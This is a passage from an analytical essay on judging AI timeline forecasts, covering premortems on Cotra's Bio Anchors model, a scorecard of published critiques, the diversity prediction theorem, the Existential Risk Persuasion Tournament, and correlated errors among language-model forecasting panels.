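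**Better forecasts.** The evidence is thinnest here, and some of it is discouraging. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) reported three preregistered studies and a pilot, with a total of 2,345 people. In two of the studies, participants made predictions about professional basketball and fantasy football. The others concerned health goals and word puzzles. As expected, the premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to act on what they had written, for instance by doing more research or changing a prediction.

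Forecasters of AI could easily do the same. When asked why their forecast failed, they may name real possibilities such as a war, a recession or a new law, but not mention that they spent only an afternoon choosing a growth rate. Requiring each person to name at least one mistake in the model itself could counter this, although Gandhi and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

Army cadets made fewer fouls in timed field exercises and fixated less on their first plan when they planned with a premortem than when they used the standard military method. Unlike forecasters, who can change only their predictions, the cadets had quick control over the result.

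### A premortem on a 2020 forecast

Bio Anchors can serve as a worked example because anyone can recalculate its dates from its growth rates. In the simplified version, the milestone is twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020. With growth of 2.5-fold a year (1.9-fold from physical compute and 1.3-fold from algorithms), it arrives in about 2050.

The group holds two premortems. In one, the members imagine that transformative AI arrived long before 2050, and in the other, that 2050 passed without it. They may use only what people knew in 2020. Their pooled list might look like this.

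| Reason for the failure | What people knew in 2020 | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms improved 1.7-fold a year | Hernandez and Brown had measured this rate in image recognition | 7 years earlier |
| AI did much of the research and doubled the pace over the second half of the distance | Writers had discussed the idea since the 1960s | 7.5 years earlier |
| Models gained as much from thinking longer as from tenfold training compute | Programs that play Go did better when they searched further ahead | 2.5 years earlier |
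| Companies doubled the length of training runs | Companies choose the length themselves | 9 months earlier |
| Training data ran short and halved the pace over the second half of the distance | By Cotra's formula, a transformative model needed about 2,000 times as many examples as GPT-3 had word fragments | 15 years later |
| Governments stopped large training runs for five years | The United States had restricted the chip supply of the Chinese company Huawei | Up to 5 years later |
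| Investment stayed flat for ten years | AI funding had collapsed after earlier booms | 4 years later |

The effects depend on the growth rates and the assumed size of each change. For example, 2.5-fold growth a year is about 0.4 orders of magnitude, so a one-off gain of one order of magnitude shortens the time needed by two and a half years. Doubling the length of training runs once gains 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about nine months.

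To rank the reasons, the group multiplies the effect of each by its probability. If it gives faster algorithms a 50% chance and a data shortage a 20% chance, the expected shifts are 3.5 years earlier for the algorithms and 3 years later for the shortage. These shifts nearly cancel, so a premortem done honestly could have left the middle date close to 2050.

The range of dates would have changed far more. If all four reasons for acceleration held, the milestone would arrive in the mid-2030s. A group that took this seriously would have replaced the single growth rate with a range and given early dates more probability, improving on Cotra's fixed growth rates.

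The exercise would still have missed a lot. At the threefold rate that Epoch AI later measured, algorithmic progress brings the date forward by about 14 years, twice as far as the list allows. The list also omits Schneider-Joseph's objection that the compute requirement had no date attached. People asked for causes of failure tend to think of events rather than flaws in the model's logic.

### Why this is weak evidence

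Every item in the table draws only on facts from 2020, but hindsight guided the choice of items. Longer training runs and longer thinking are included because analysts have since found that they mattered. A real group in autumn 2020 might have spent most of its time on the pandemic and never thought of either. It might also have listed thirty reasons and ranked the useful ones low.

The sizes of the effects have the same problem. Someone who didn't know about reasoning models would have had little basis for equating longer thinking with a tenfold increase in training compute, and could as easily have chosen a factor of two or a thousand. The probabilities are also easier to set for someone who knows that algorithms sped up and that a data shortage hadn't halted progress by 2026.

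The choice of forecast is also biased. Bio Anchors is a natural example because it is famous for predicting dates that were too late, so any exercise that moves its dates earlier looks helpful. The same exercise might have made a good forecast worse. A fair test would include forecasts that came true and measure how often a premortem would have made them less accurate.

Cotra had also done part of the work, since she knew that algorithmic progress was the least-studied component of her forecast. A premortem could have helped by prompting her or a colleague to revisit it, but Gandhi and colleagues found no increase in that kind of follow-up.

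### A trial on AI forecasts

None of the trials by Veinott, Gallop, Keysor, Gandhi and their colleagues asked for forecasts about AI, and Keysor and colleagues left it to later studies to measure effects on forecasts. A suitable trial would need forecasters who don't know the answers and questions that resolve soon enough to score.

Researchers could recruit several hundred people from an existing forecasting panel and give them about thirty questions that resolve within a year. The questions should cover test scores, company revenue, laws and security incidents, because people who predict one of these well may predict another badly. Everyone would first give a probability or a range for each question. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to do a premortem in both directions, list reasons for and against, or spend the same amount of time reviewing their answers however they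 liked. Everyone would then submit revised forecasts.

Once the outcomes were known, the researchers would compare how much each group's scores had improved. Judges who didn't know which group had written each reason would also record which reasons had come true and changed the result, and how many had not. This would show whether a group that listed more reasons had also listed better ones.

The premortem group might still score better only because it became less confident, which by itself improves the scores of overconfident people. To check, the researchers could lower the confidence of the free-review group's forecasts by the same average amount. If the premortem group still scored better, the reasons it came up with probably helped. If not, a simple rule to widen every range would work as well and take far less time.

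Thirty questions would also provide less evidence than thirty independent ones, because one driver can affect many of them. For example, a breakthrough in training could raise test scores, revenue and public concern together, and a premortem group that happened to think of it would score well on all three. Repeating the trial over several years would reduce this problem, but one-year questions would still reveal more about drivers that act quickly, such as a new way of using compute, than about slow ones, such as a shortage of data or a gradual change in how businesses work.

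## How often did critics name the missing variable in advance?

In a premortem, forecasters look for faults in their own work. Outsiders have less reason to protect a forecast, so organisations often use a red team, a group asked to find a plan's weak points. Most critics of the best-known AI forecasts did similar work without being asked, and published it with dates. A critic deserves full credit if, before the outcome was known, they named a driver that was missing or wrong and predicted the direction of the error.

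### Yudkowsky on methods nobody had invented yet

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Bio Anchors, Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, through imaginary conversations with forecasters. He argued that the arrival date depends on the hardware available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at that level of knowledge. He said forecasters can graph the first but not the second, and know almost nothing about the third. He expected Cotra's dates to be too late because, over thirty years, researchers would find methods that used computing power in ways she hadn't imagined.

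The Open Philanthropy character answers that the model already accounts for better methods, because the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky checks this rate against past results. It implies that methods from 2006 could match any deep-learning result of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute, and that a language model without the Transformer design, invented in 2017, could match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. He finds both implausible. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs later supported him on the second, because the compute gap was far more than twofold even in small models. The test is good evidence that Cotra's rate was too low, but Yudkowsky uses it to reject the idea of treating progress in methods as a steady rate.

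Yudkowsky looks right about the date so far. In the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Alexander finds no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict, but credits him with the broader argument that AI would come before 2050, either because existing methods succeeded early or because researchers found better ones. An early date would fit both possibilities, so it does little to support Yudkowsky's view about new methods.

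Yudkowsky's side guesses did less well. He doubted that mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time, would prove useful. Many leading models now use it, including DeepSeek-V3. He also suspected that if the GPT design were enlarged to the size Cotra had calculated for a human brain, with no other changes, it would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has run that experiment, because developers changed their training methods as they scaled up.

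His general argument would also have failed in an earlier case. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI around 2010, when computers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. The Open Philanthropy character points out that Yudkowsky's reasoning would have implied that Moravec's date was too late as well, since engineers would probably find something more efficient than a brain. Computers reached that power by 2010 without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, and admits that as a teenager he wore a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" on it.

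Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky had compared it with a long series of failed forecasts that all put AI about thirty years away, and Karnofsky thought this comparison did little to undermine the report. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that the report had most of the specific weaknesses he had heard about, but he valued its method for setting limits on when AI might arrive.

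In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her model had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median around 2050. Her median had since moved to 2040. Yudkowsky had predicted a shift in that direction, but the timing alone doesn't show that he persuaded her.

### Nostalgebraist's main point and his aside

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast depended on Moore's law, the long trend of computer chips becoming cheaper and more powerful. He varied how far the price of compute could fall and recalculated the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100. It was 34% with no improvement in price, 52% with an 864-fold improvement, and 78% with the full improvement Cotra had assumed.

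A defender of the report replied that these results were reasonable. The model spreads its probability over about twenty orders of magnitude of compute, so three more orders should add about 15 percentage points, and they added 18. The limit on price also matters much more for 2100 than for the next ten or twenty years. Alexander now thinks AI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down. If so, the objection will have made little difference.

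Nostalgebraist also said, almost in passing, that readers should distrust the forecast of algorithmic progress because it was based on one study of image classifiers. This point turned out to matter much more than his main one. But he didn't predict whether progress would be faster or slower, and Cotra had already written in the report that she had studied this component least, so his remark drew attention to her warning but added little to it.

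Another writer misreported his argument, taking the 34% to be the result of a 144-fold improvement. This made the model look absurd, and the writer had to publish a correction. Anyone who scores critics using later summaries risks giving them credit or blame for someone else's mistake.

### Hobbhahn's revised model

Marius Hobbhahn made the most specific critique of Bio Anchors. In 2022 he listed his disagreements with Cotra, changed her inputs to match, and reran the model. His best-guess version gave a median of 2036, compared with her original 2052.

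Cotra had assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. Hobbhahn used 1.3 to 1.6 years, or 1.5- to 1.7-fold. His change was in the right direction, but Epoch AI later measured a threefold rate, so he had corrected only about a quarter of Cotra's error in orders of magnitude a year. Even his aggressive version went no higher than twofold.

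His objection to Cotra's single-valued growth rates was also right. He also named a driver missing from her model, AI speeding up AI research, which Davidson included in 2023. METR's estimate that Anthropic's research has accelerated suggests this driver now matters, although its effects came too late to explain much of the original error.

Only one of his changes to the model made the dates later. He expected the price of computing hardware to fall more slowly than Cotra did. In December 2023 he added a note that he had probably been wrong.

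Hobbhahn's lower estimate of the computation needed to run a transformative model probably moved his date as much as his change to algorithmic progress, which people now mainly remember. He lowered the estimate by one and a half orders of magnitude. By Cotra's formula, that lowers the training requirement by about 2.7 orders, since a smaller model also needs less data. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors from the premortem example, this brings the date forward by about seven years, and raising algorithmic progress from 1.3- to 1.6-fold brings it forward by about six. Nobody can check the lower requirement until someone trains such a model.

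Hobbhahn's personal median in 2022 was also later than his version of the model's. It was 2041, close to Cotra's updated 2040, partly because he allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions. He later moved it to 2030 or earlier. His critique could not have caused Cotra's update, because he wrote it afterwards. He noted that his disagreements still applied.

### Critics who expected later dates or only more uncertainty

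Some critics thought Bio Anchors might be too optimistic about how soon AI would arrive. A review from April 2022, which won a prize in a red-teaming contest, argued that the neural-network designs of the time might never scale to human-level AI. It also questioned whether repeating evolution's search on a computer was a safe upper limit, since nobody knows how to define a set of designs that is small enough to search and certain to include one that works. Progress since then makes the first concern look less likely to be right, but only a system that reaches human level could settle it, so the judges had to assess the argument long before anyone could check it.

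*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that the report's estimates of required compute covered more than twenty orders of magnitude, so reading the report shouldn't make anyone much more certain about the date. The comment didn't predict in which direction the report would be wrong.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* checked whether Karnofsky had accurately summarised the reports he relied on. For Bio Anchors, he had given a chance of more than 10% by 2036, and the red team read the figure as 18%. It judged the two sets of numbers essentially in agreement. This kind of check is useful for testing a summary, but it can't reveal a driver that all the underlying reports left out, because it takes those reports as given.

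### Davidson's model and GATE

One critic of Davidson's model found a hidden relation between inputs by reading its code. Users set T, the compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks, and G, the factor by which this exceeds the compute needed for 20% of them. The code then works out the requirement for easier tasks:

compute for 20% of tasks = T / G

compute for 5% of tasks = T / G^(9.5/7)

Davidson's standard values are T = 10^36 and G = 10^4, which put 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP and 5% at about 4 × 10^30. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute, and raises T to 10^39 and G to 10^7, the requirement for 20% stays at 10^32, but the requirement for 5% falls to about 3 × 10^29. Making the hardest tasks harder therefore reduces the compute needed to automate the easiest ones by more than a factor of ten. In the full model, this change brings forward the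 surge of investment, which starts at 6% automation, by about two and a half years.

Ordinary sensitivity analysis wouldn't have identified this as a mistake, because the relation is part of the model's structure. The critic replaced it with one that kept the early tasks fixed, and Davidson's comments improved the critique. The relation can push dates in either direction, depending on what the user changes, and nobody has good enough data on automation to test it. The critic deliberately kept Davidson's parameter values, so the critique didn't address the slow growth in effective compute that Crox later corrected.

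Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE, a model in which AI automation earns money that investors spend on more chip factories. In comments hosted by Epoch AI, he wrote that the model's assumptions effectively left out AI that works faster or better than people, so he expected its projected growth to be too slow. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median.

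Greenblatt also pointed out that GATE didn't seem to separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and inference. He thought research used more than either. Denain and Wu's later figures on final training runs support the comparison with training. But Greenblatt didn't estimate how much this would change GATE's results, so it's still unclear whether the omission matters. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed some sections, and was unsure whether the model covered some of what he thought was missing.

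### titotal and the AI 2027 timelines

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the forecast behind AI 2027. The pseudonymous critic objected to its growth curves, which had AI's time horizon growing at an ever faster rate, and argued that the model left out important variables. Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, checked the critique for errors before publication. He had already released an updated model on 8 June, eleven days earlier, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

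*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms but accepts that the original model had important limitations and a few outright errors. Fixing all the problems identified by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. This is the clearest case of a forecast changing in response to critics. Kokotajlo also moved his median from 2027 to 2028, but *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes that change to events since publication.

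The correction may not have made the forecast more accurate. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected even a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, in 2027. If a superhuman coder arrives in February 2028, the original median will have been six months too early and the corrected one 21 months too late. Critics who correct real errors can still make a forecast worse if those errors were compensating for something else the model left out.

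Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who contributed to AI 2027, also predicted a later date than its main authors did. If they prove right, they will deserve credit for the forecast. But a later date doesn't identify a missing driver, so it can't be scored in the same way as an objection.

### Scoring the critics

The table lists the main objections, including those that now look wrong.

| Objection | Predicted error | What happened by December 2026 | Change to the forecast |
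| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky: new methods will replace current ones | Dates too late | Dates look late, but the reason is disputed | Cotra moved earlier in 2022, cause unclear |
| Yudkowsky: the algorithmic rate fails on past results | Progress too slow | Right | Same as above |
| Nostalgebraist: the forecast depends on Moore's law | Too much confidence | Has mattered little | None known |
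| Nostalgebraist: weak evidence on algorithms | None given | Right about the weak point | None known |
| Hobbhahn: algorithms improve faster | Dates too late | Right, but the correction was too small | None known |
| Hobbhahn: AI will speed up AI research | Dates too late | Effects visible by 2026 | Davidson included it in 2023 |
| Hobbhahn: growth rates should be distributions | Range too narrow | Right | None known |
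| Hobbhahn: hardware prices will fall more slowly | Dates too early | Hobbhahn withdrew it | None known |
| Prize-winning review: current designs may not scale | Dates too early | Looks less likely | None known |
| Davidson's critic: wrong link between easy and hard tasks | Either direction | Untested | None known |
| Greenblatt: GATE ignores superhuman performance | Growth too slow | Untested | None known |
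| Greenblatt: GATE doesn't divide compute by use | None given | Right about research and training, effect unknown | None known |
| titotal: flawed growth curves and missing variables | Dates too early | Untested | Median moved 27 months later |

Four of the 13 objections deserve full credit. They are Yudkowsky's test of the algorithmic rate and Hobbhahn's points about algorithms, AI research and distributions. Two of the four concern the same parameter. Another three objections were partly right, three look wrong or unimportant so far, and three are untested. Only one of the four, Hobbhahn's point about AI speeding up research, named a driver that Bio Anchors left out completely. Bio Anchors also left out longer training runs and extra thinking time, and Hobbhahn doesn't mention either in the summary of his disagreements.

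Some successes are likely even if critics are guessing. Cotra divided her model into four main components: the compute requirement, algorithmic progress, the price of compute and spending. Suppose one of them turns out to contain the main error. A critic who picks a component at random and guesses the direction has a one in eight chance of getting both right. For n independent critics:

chance that at least one is right = 1 − (7/8)^n

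If each critic independently has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the missing variable, the chance that at least one gets it right is 33% for three critics and 74% for ten. If people later remember only the critic who guessed right, luck can look like insight. A fair scorer would therefore list everything each critic wrote before looking at the outcome, and give less credit for repeating a warning the forecaster had already published.

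The scorer should also apply all of a critic's corrections together, because some offset each other. Hobbhahn's revised model included his mistake about hardware prices, which made its dates later, but his changes together still moved the median 16 years earlier. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, his version will have been four years late and Cotra's twenty. This comparison measures the usefulness of his advice better than any single correction does. Yudkowsky is harder to score because he offered few numbers. Alexander mentions in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

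### What the useful critiques had in common

Hobbhahn and the critic of Davidson's model each changed a specific assumption in the forecaster's own model and reported how far the answer moved. titotal also did detailed calculations and shared the code behind the critique's graphs. Forecasters can act on this kind of criticism because they can reproduce it and accept one part without accepting the rest. It was possible only because Cotra, Davidson and the AI 2027 team had published their models in enough detail.

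Changing an input and reporting the results doesn't guarantee that a critic will choose the right variable. Nostalgebraist did this, but his main target was a limit on hardware prices that has hardly mattered. Yudkowsky was right about the direction without building an alternative model. Specific critiques may also look more successful simply because vague ones can't be clearly right or wrong.

Four successes out of 13 objections can't be treated as a general success rate for critics. The objections cover only four forecasting efforts, and nine are about Bio Anchors. The verdicts on those nine depend largely on when transformative AI arrives, so several would reverse if it didn't arrive until the 2050s. The critics also weren't independent, since many published on the same few websites and had read one another's work.

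The sample is also biased towards critiques that people still discuss. In his retrospective, Alexander describes Yudkowsky's and Nostalgebraist's critiques of Bio Anchors as the rare good ones, and separately praises Hobbhahn's. He chose all three after he knew which parameter had gone wrong. Nobody has compiled a full list of the objections critics raised from 2020 to 2022, so we can't tell how many equally confident ones turned out to be wrong.

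## Do diverse models and forecasters catch what each one leaves out?

Critics of a forecast often disagree about what it leaves out, and nobody can tell at the time who is right. A group can avoid choosing between them by averaging forecasts that rest on different assumptions and data. If only some forecasters include a driver, the average will still contain part of its effect.

### What averaging removes

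The social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, expresses the benefit as an equation that he calls the diversity prediction theorem. Let s₁ to sₙ be the forecasts, c their average and θ the true value:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts, which measures how far they spread around their own average. To derive this, split each forecaster's error into two parts and square it:

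sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Averaging over the forecasters removes the middle term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Moving the variance to the other side gives the theorem. The table applies it to an example where the true value is 10.

| Forecasts | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
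| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 25.67 | 0.67 | 25 |
| 4, 5, 12 | 7 | 21.67 | 12.67 | 9 |
| 4, 5, −3 | 2 | 76.67 | 12.67 | 64 |

The top row could be three forecasters who all leave out the same driver, whose effect is about 5. They agree closely, so averaging removes almost none of their error. In the middle row, one forecaster includes the driver but overstates it, and the group's error is much smaller. The bottom row has the same variance as the middle one but a far larger error, because the outlying forecast is further from the truth. More disagreement therefore doesn't help if it comes from much worse forecasts.

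Yudkowsky argues in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* that Page has only rearranged a standard result in statistics, and that the result is no reason to defer to a majority. The theorem guarantees that the squared error of the group's average is no larger than the members' average squared error. But the group's average can do worse than the best member. In the middle row, the forecaster who said 12 had a squared error of 4, less than half the group's.

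Averaging works very well when people have no common reason to be wrong. Page's example is a contest in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses had an average squared error of 2,956.0 and a variance of 2,955.4, and the difference, 0.6, is the squared error of the average guess. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the average of all the guesses was off by less than one pound.

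Another formula on Page's slides shows what happens when errors are shared:

expected squared error of the average = B² + V/n + C × (n − 1)/n

B is the forecasters' average bias, V is the average variance of their individual errors, and C is the average covariance, which measures how much those errors move together. Adding forecasters shrinks only the middle term. Suppose 100 forecasters all leave out a driver that would add 5 to their forecasts, and their other errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Their average will be about 5 too low. A second group of 100 with the same omission would get almost exactly the same average, so the estimate would look precise.

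If 20 of the 100 included the driver, the average error would fall from 5 to 4. The median, which many forecasting groups use because a few wild answers can't distort it, would still be about 4.7 too low. In the small example, the median of 4, 5 and 12 is 5, even though the one person who included the driver answered 12.

### A tournament with 169 forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. The institute put them in teams and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

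| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, so no weighted average of their forecasts could have assigned these results a probability higher than the experts' 24.6%. The four results also aren't independent tests, because better language models raised all of them.

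Both groups erred in the opposite direction on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Averaging the two forecasts gives $4.00, with a squared error of 12.25, only 2% below the two groups' average squared error of 12.5.

Across all the resolved questions, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a rule predicting no change, but they didn't beat simple trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept following their trend. Extrapolation would do badly if a neglected driver changed, so these questions provide little test of what the forecasters' reasoning adds.

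Short-term accuracy also couldn't settle the disagreement about long-term risk. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, and individuals' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

There may also have been fewer independent views than participants. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another at length. The AI Digest survey had a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey's respondents as roughly "junior AI professionals" with views common in AI safety.

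### What the participants made of Bio Anchors

Several tournament questions closely matched inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the two sets of forecasts, and we can now check some of them against later evidence.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $178 million by October 2024 |
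| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Above both by 2023 |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 32% | 9% | 34% to 91% |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | About 3-fold |

The training cost comes from Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year*, and the later range for spending growth comes from Epoch AI. The comparison is rough because the tournament's questions covered the retail price of chips, while large companies pay perhaps a half or a third of that, and covered algorithms for image recognition only.

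The superforecasters were slightly closer on algorithms, the input Cotra got most wrong. But their spending forecasts were much too low, and Astral Codex Ten lists spending among Cotra's successes. Putting their medians into Cotra's model moved its forecast from about 2050 to about 2090. Averaging the two dates would have given 2070, which now looks worse than Cotra's date alone.

Combining the better inputs would have helped a little. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors, replacing the 1.3-fold yearly gain from algorithms with the superforecasters' 1.5-fold gain moves the forecast from 2050 to about 2046. But in 2022 nobody knew which source to use for each input.

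The experts made much the same mistakes as the superforecasters. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* put both groups' answers into Epoch AI's model, which gave median dates of 2065 for the superforecasters and 2052 for the experts, compared with 2036 for Epoch AI's own inputs. The upper ends of the groups' 90% ranges were 1.6-fold and 1.7-fold a year for algorithmic progress, and 11% and 20% for spending growth. The two groups' ranges overlapped, but all of them were below the later estimates.

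The tournament had no question about how much compute a transformative model would need, although Hadshar notes that Cotra's model is very sensitive to this input. A larger or more varied crowd couldn't have corrected the omission, because participants could only answer the questions the organisers wrote.

The superforecasters' own forecast was also much lower than their inputs implied. With those inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance that a developer could afford the necessary compute by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by that year. The survey's definition explains part of the gap, since it required world output to grow by more than 15% in one year. Most of the gap probably comes from doubts about Cotra's model itself, which a comparison of inputs can't show.

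### Three routes to the same date

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that three ways of setting up its model gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. To estimate how much effective compute that milestone requires, one method extrapolates the time horizon of coding tasks, another the uplift that AI gives a company's programmers, and the third the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters before seeing the results and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

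The methods differ only in how they set the compute requirement. They share the same projections of compute and research staff, and the same equations for how AI speeds up research. If chip production falls short of the projections, all three dates move later. The group acknowledged that it hadn't updated its input data since December and that the model had no separate term for shortages of training data.

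The evidence overlaps too. The uplift method relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted using the trend in a capability index. The revenue method also fits revenue to a capability index, and Kokotajlo and colleagues based their estimate of revenue growth largely on Anthropic's.

The same people also set the parameters for all three methods. A simple version of the uplift calculation shows how much their choices matter. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed from AI, doubles at a steady rate:

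months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months, which put the milestone 21 months away. Changing only the doubling time to 3.5 months gives 15 months, and changing only today's uplift to 1.2 gives 33 months. Someone who already expects a certain date can therefore unintentionally choose reasonable-looking parameters that produce it. The group admitted this possibility and tried to choose parameters without looking at the results, although Lifland had seen output from the simple uplift model before setting his.

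How much the agreement is worth depends on ρ, the correlation between the methods' errors. If n forecasts have errors of equal size and no common bias, they are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.5, the three count as only 1.5 independent methods, and at 0.8 they count as about 1.15. If each method alone has a typical error of two years, averaging three independent ones reduces it to 1.2 years, but at a correlation of 0.8 it only falls to 1.9. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but the parts the methods share suggest that it is high.

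The group had worried that nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Agreement with two other ways of setting the requirement makes a huge mistake in that number less likely. But the agreement isn't evidence for the projections that all three methods use, and it gave no advance sign of the speedup at Anthropic that METR's November estimate implied.

### When AI models make the same mistakes

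AI models could supply large panels of forecasters cheaply. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that took the median forecast of 12 language models on each of 31 tournament questions. The result was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters, though 31 questions are too few to rule out a substantial difference. The main concern is that the 12 models may be too alike to provide nearly that many independent opinions.

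*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a set of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the most accurate models for a panel may make it less diverse.

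Using one model to check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Voting can therefore discard a correct answer that some model has found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. A vote could likewise discard a neglected driver that only one model named.

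Legal questions have known answers, so they are only an indirect guide to forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

This correlation isn't all due to shared misconceptions. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who always say 50% have identical errors on every question, even if neither holds any false belief. Averaging their forecasts doesn't improve accuracy, so the measure is useful for judging a panel, but it can't show why its members make similar errors. Some of the questions and their answers were probably also in the models' training data, but removing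 the most likely cases left the correlation at 0.78.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions to find the best panel of five forecasts. That panel combined two forecasts from an open model trained specifically for forecasting with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but it agreed less with the others. Removing it lowered the panel's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. These gains are small. They are probably also somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best of 101 panels using the same questions they scored it on.

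*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion between models improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model. Giving each model different evidence also kept the models from simply following one another. The survey recommends that anyone testing a group of models report both which models it includes and how much evidence they share.

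Adding people to a panel of AI models may bring in less diversity than expected. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors across five subject areas resembled the models' errors, which suggests that models learned some of their biases from people. Five subject areas are very little data, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about the Forecasting Research Institute's automated dashboard of AI risk, where similar estimates from several models could reflect the same human writing.

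### Building models that differ on purpose

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built similar forecasting models, and combining them barely improved on the best one. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, compared the error of each model whose forecasts American health authorities collected with the error of a rule that repeated the latest figure. The median model scored 0.87 relative to that rule and the best scored 0.67, where lower is better. A combination of 28 models scored 0.66.

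Most teams used similar methods and the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The average correlation between models' errors was about 0.60 in the sample that Dudley and Eisenberg analysed. The formula then makes 28 models worth only 1.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7. It also predicts a combined error of about 0.68, close to the real result:

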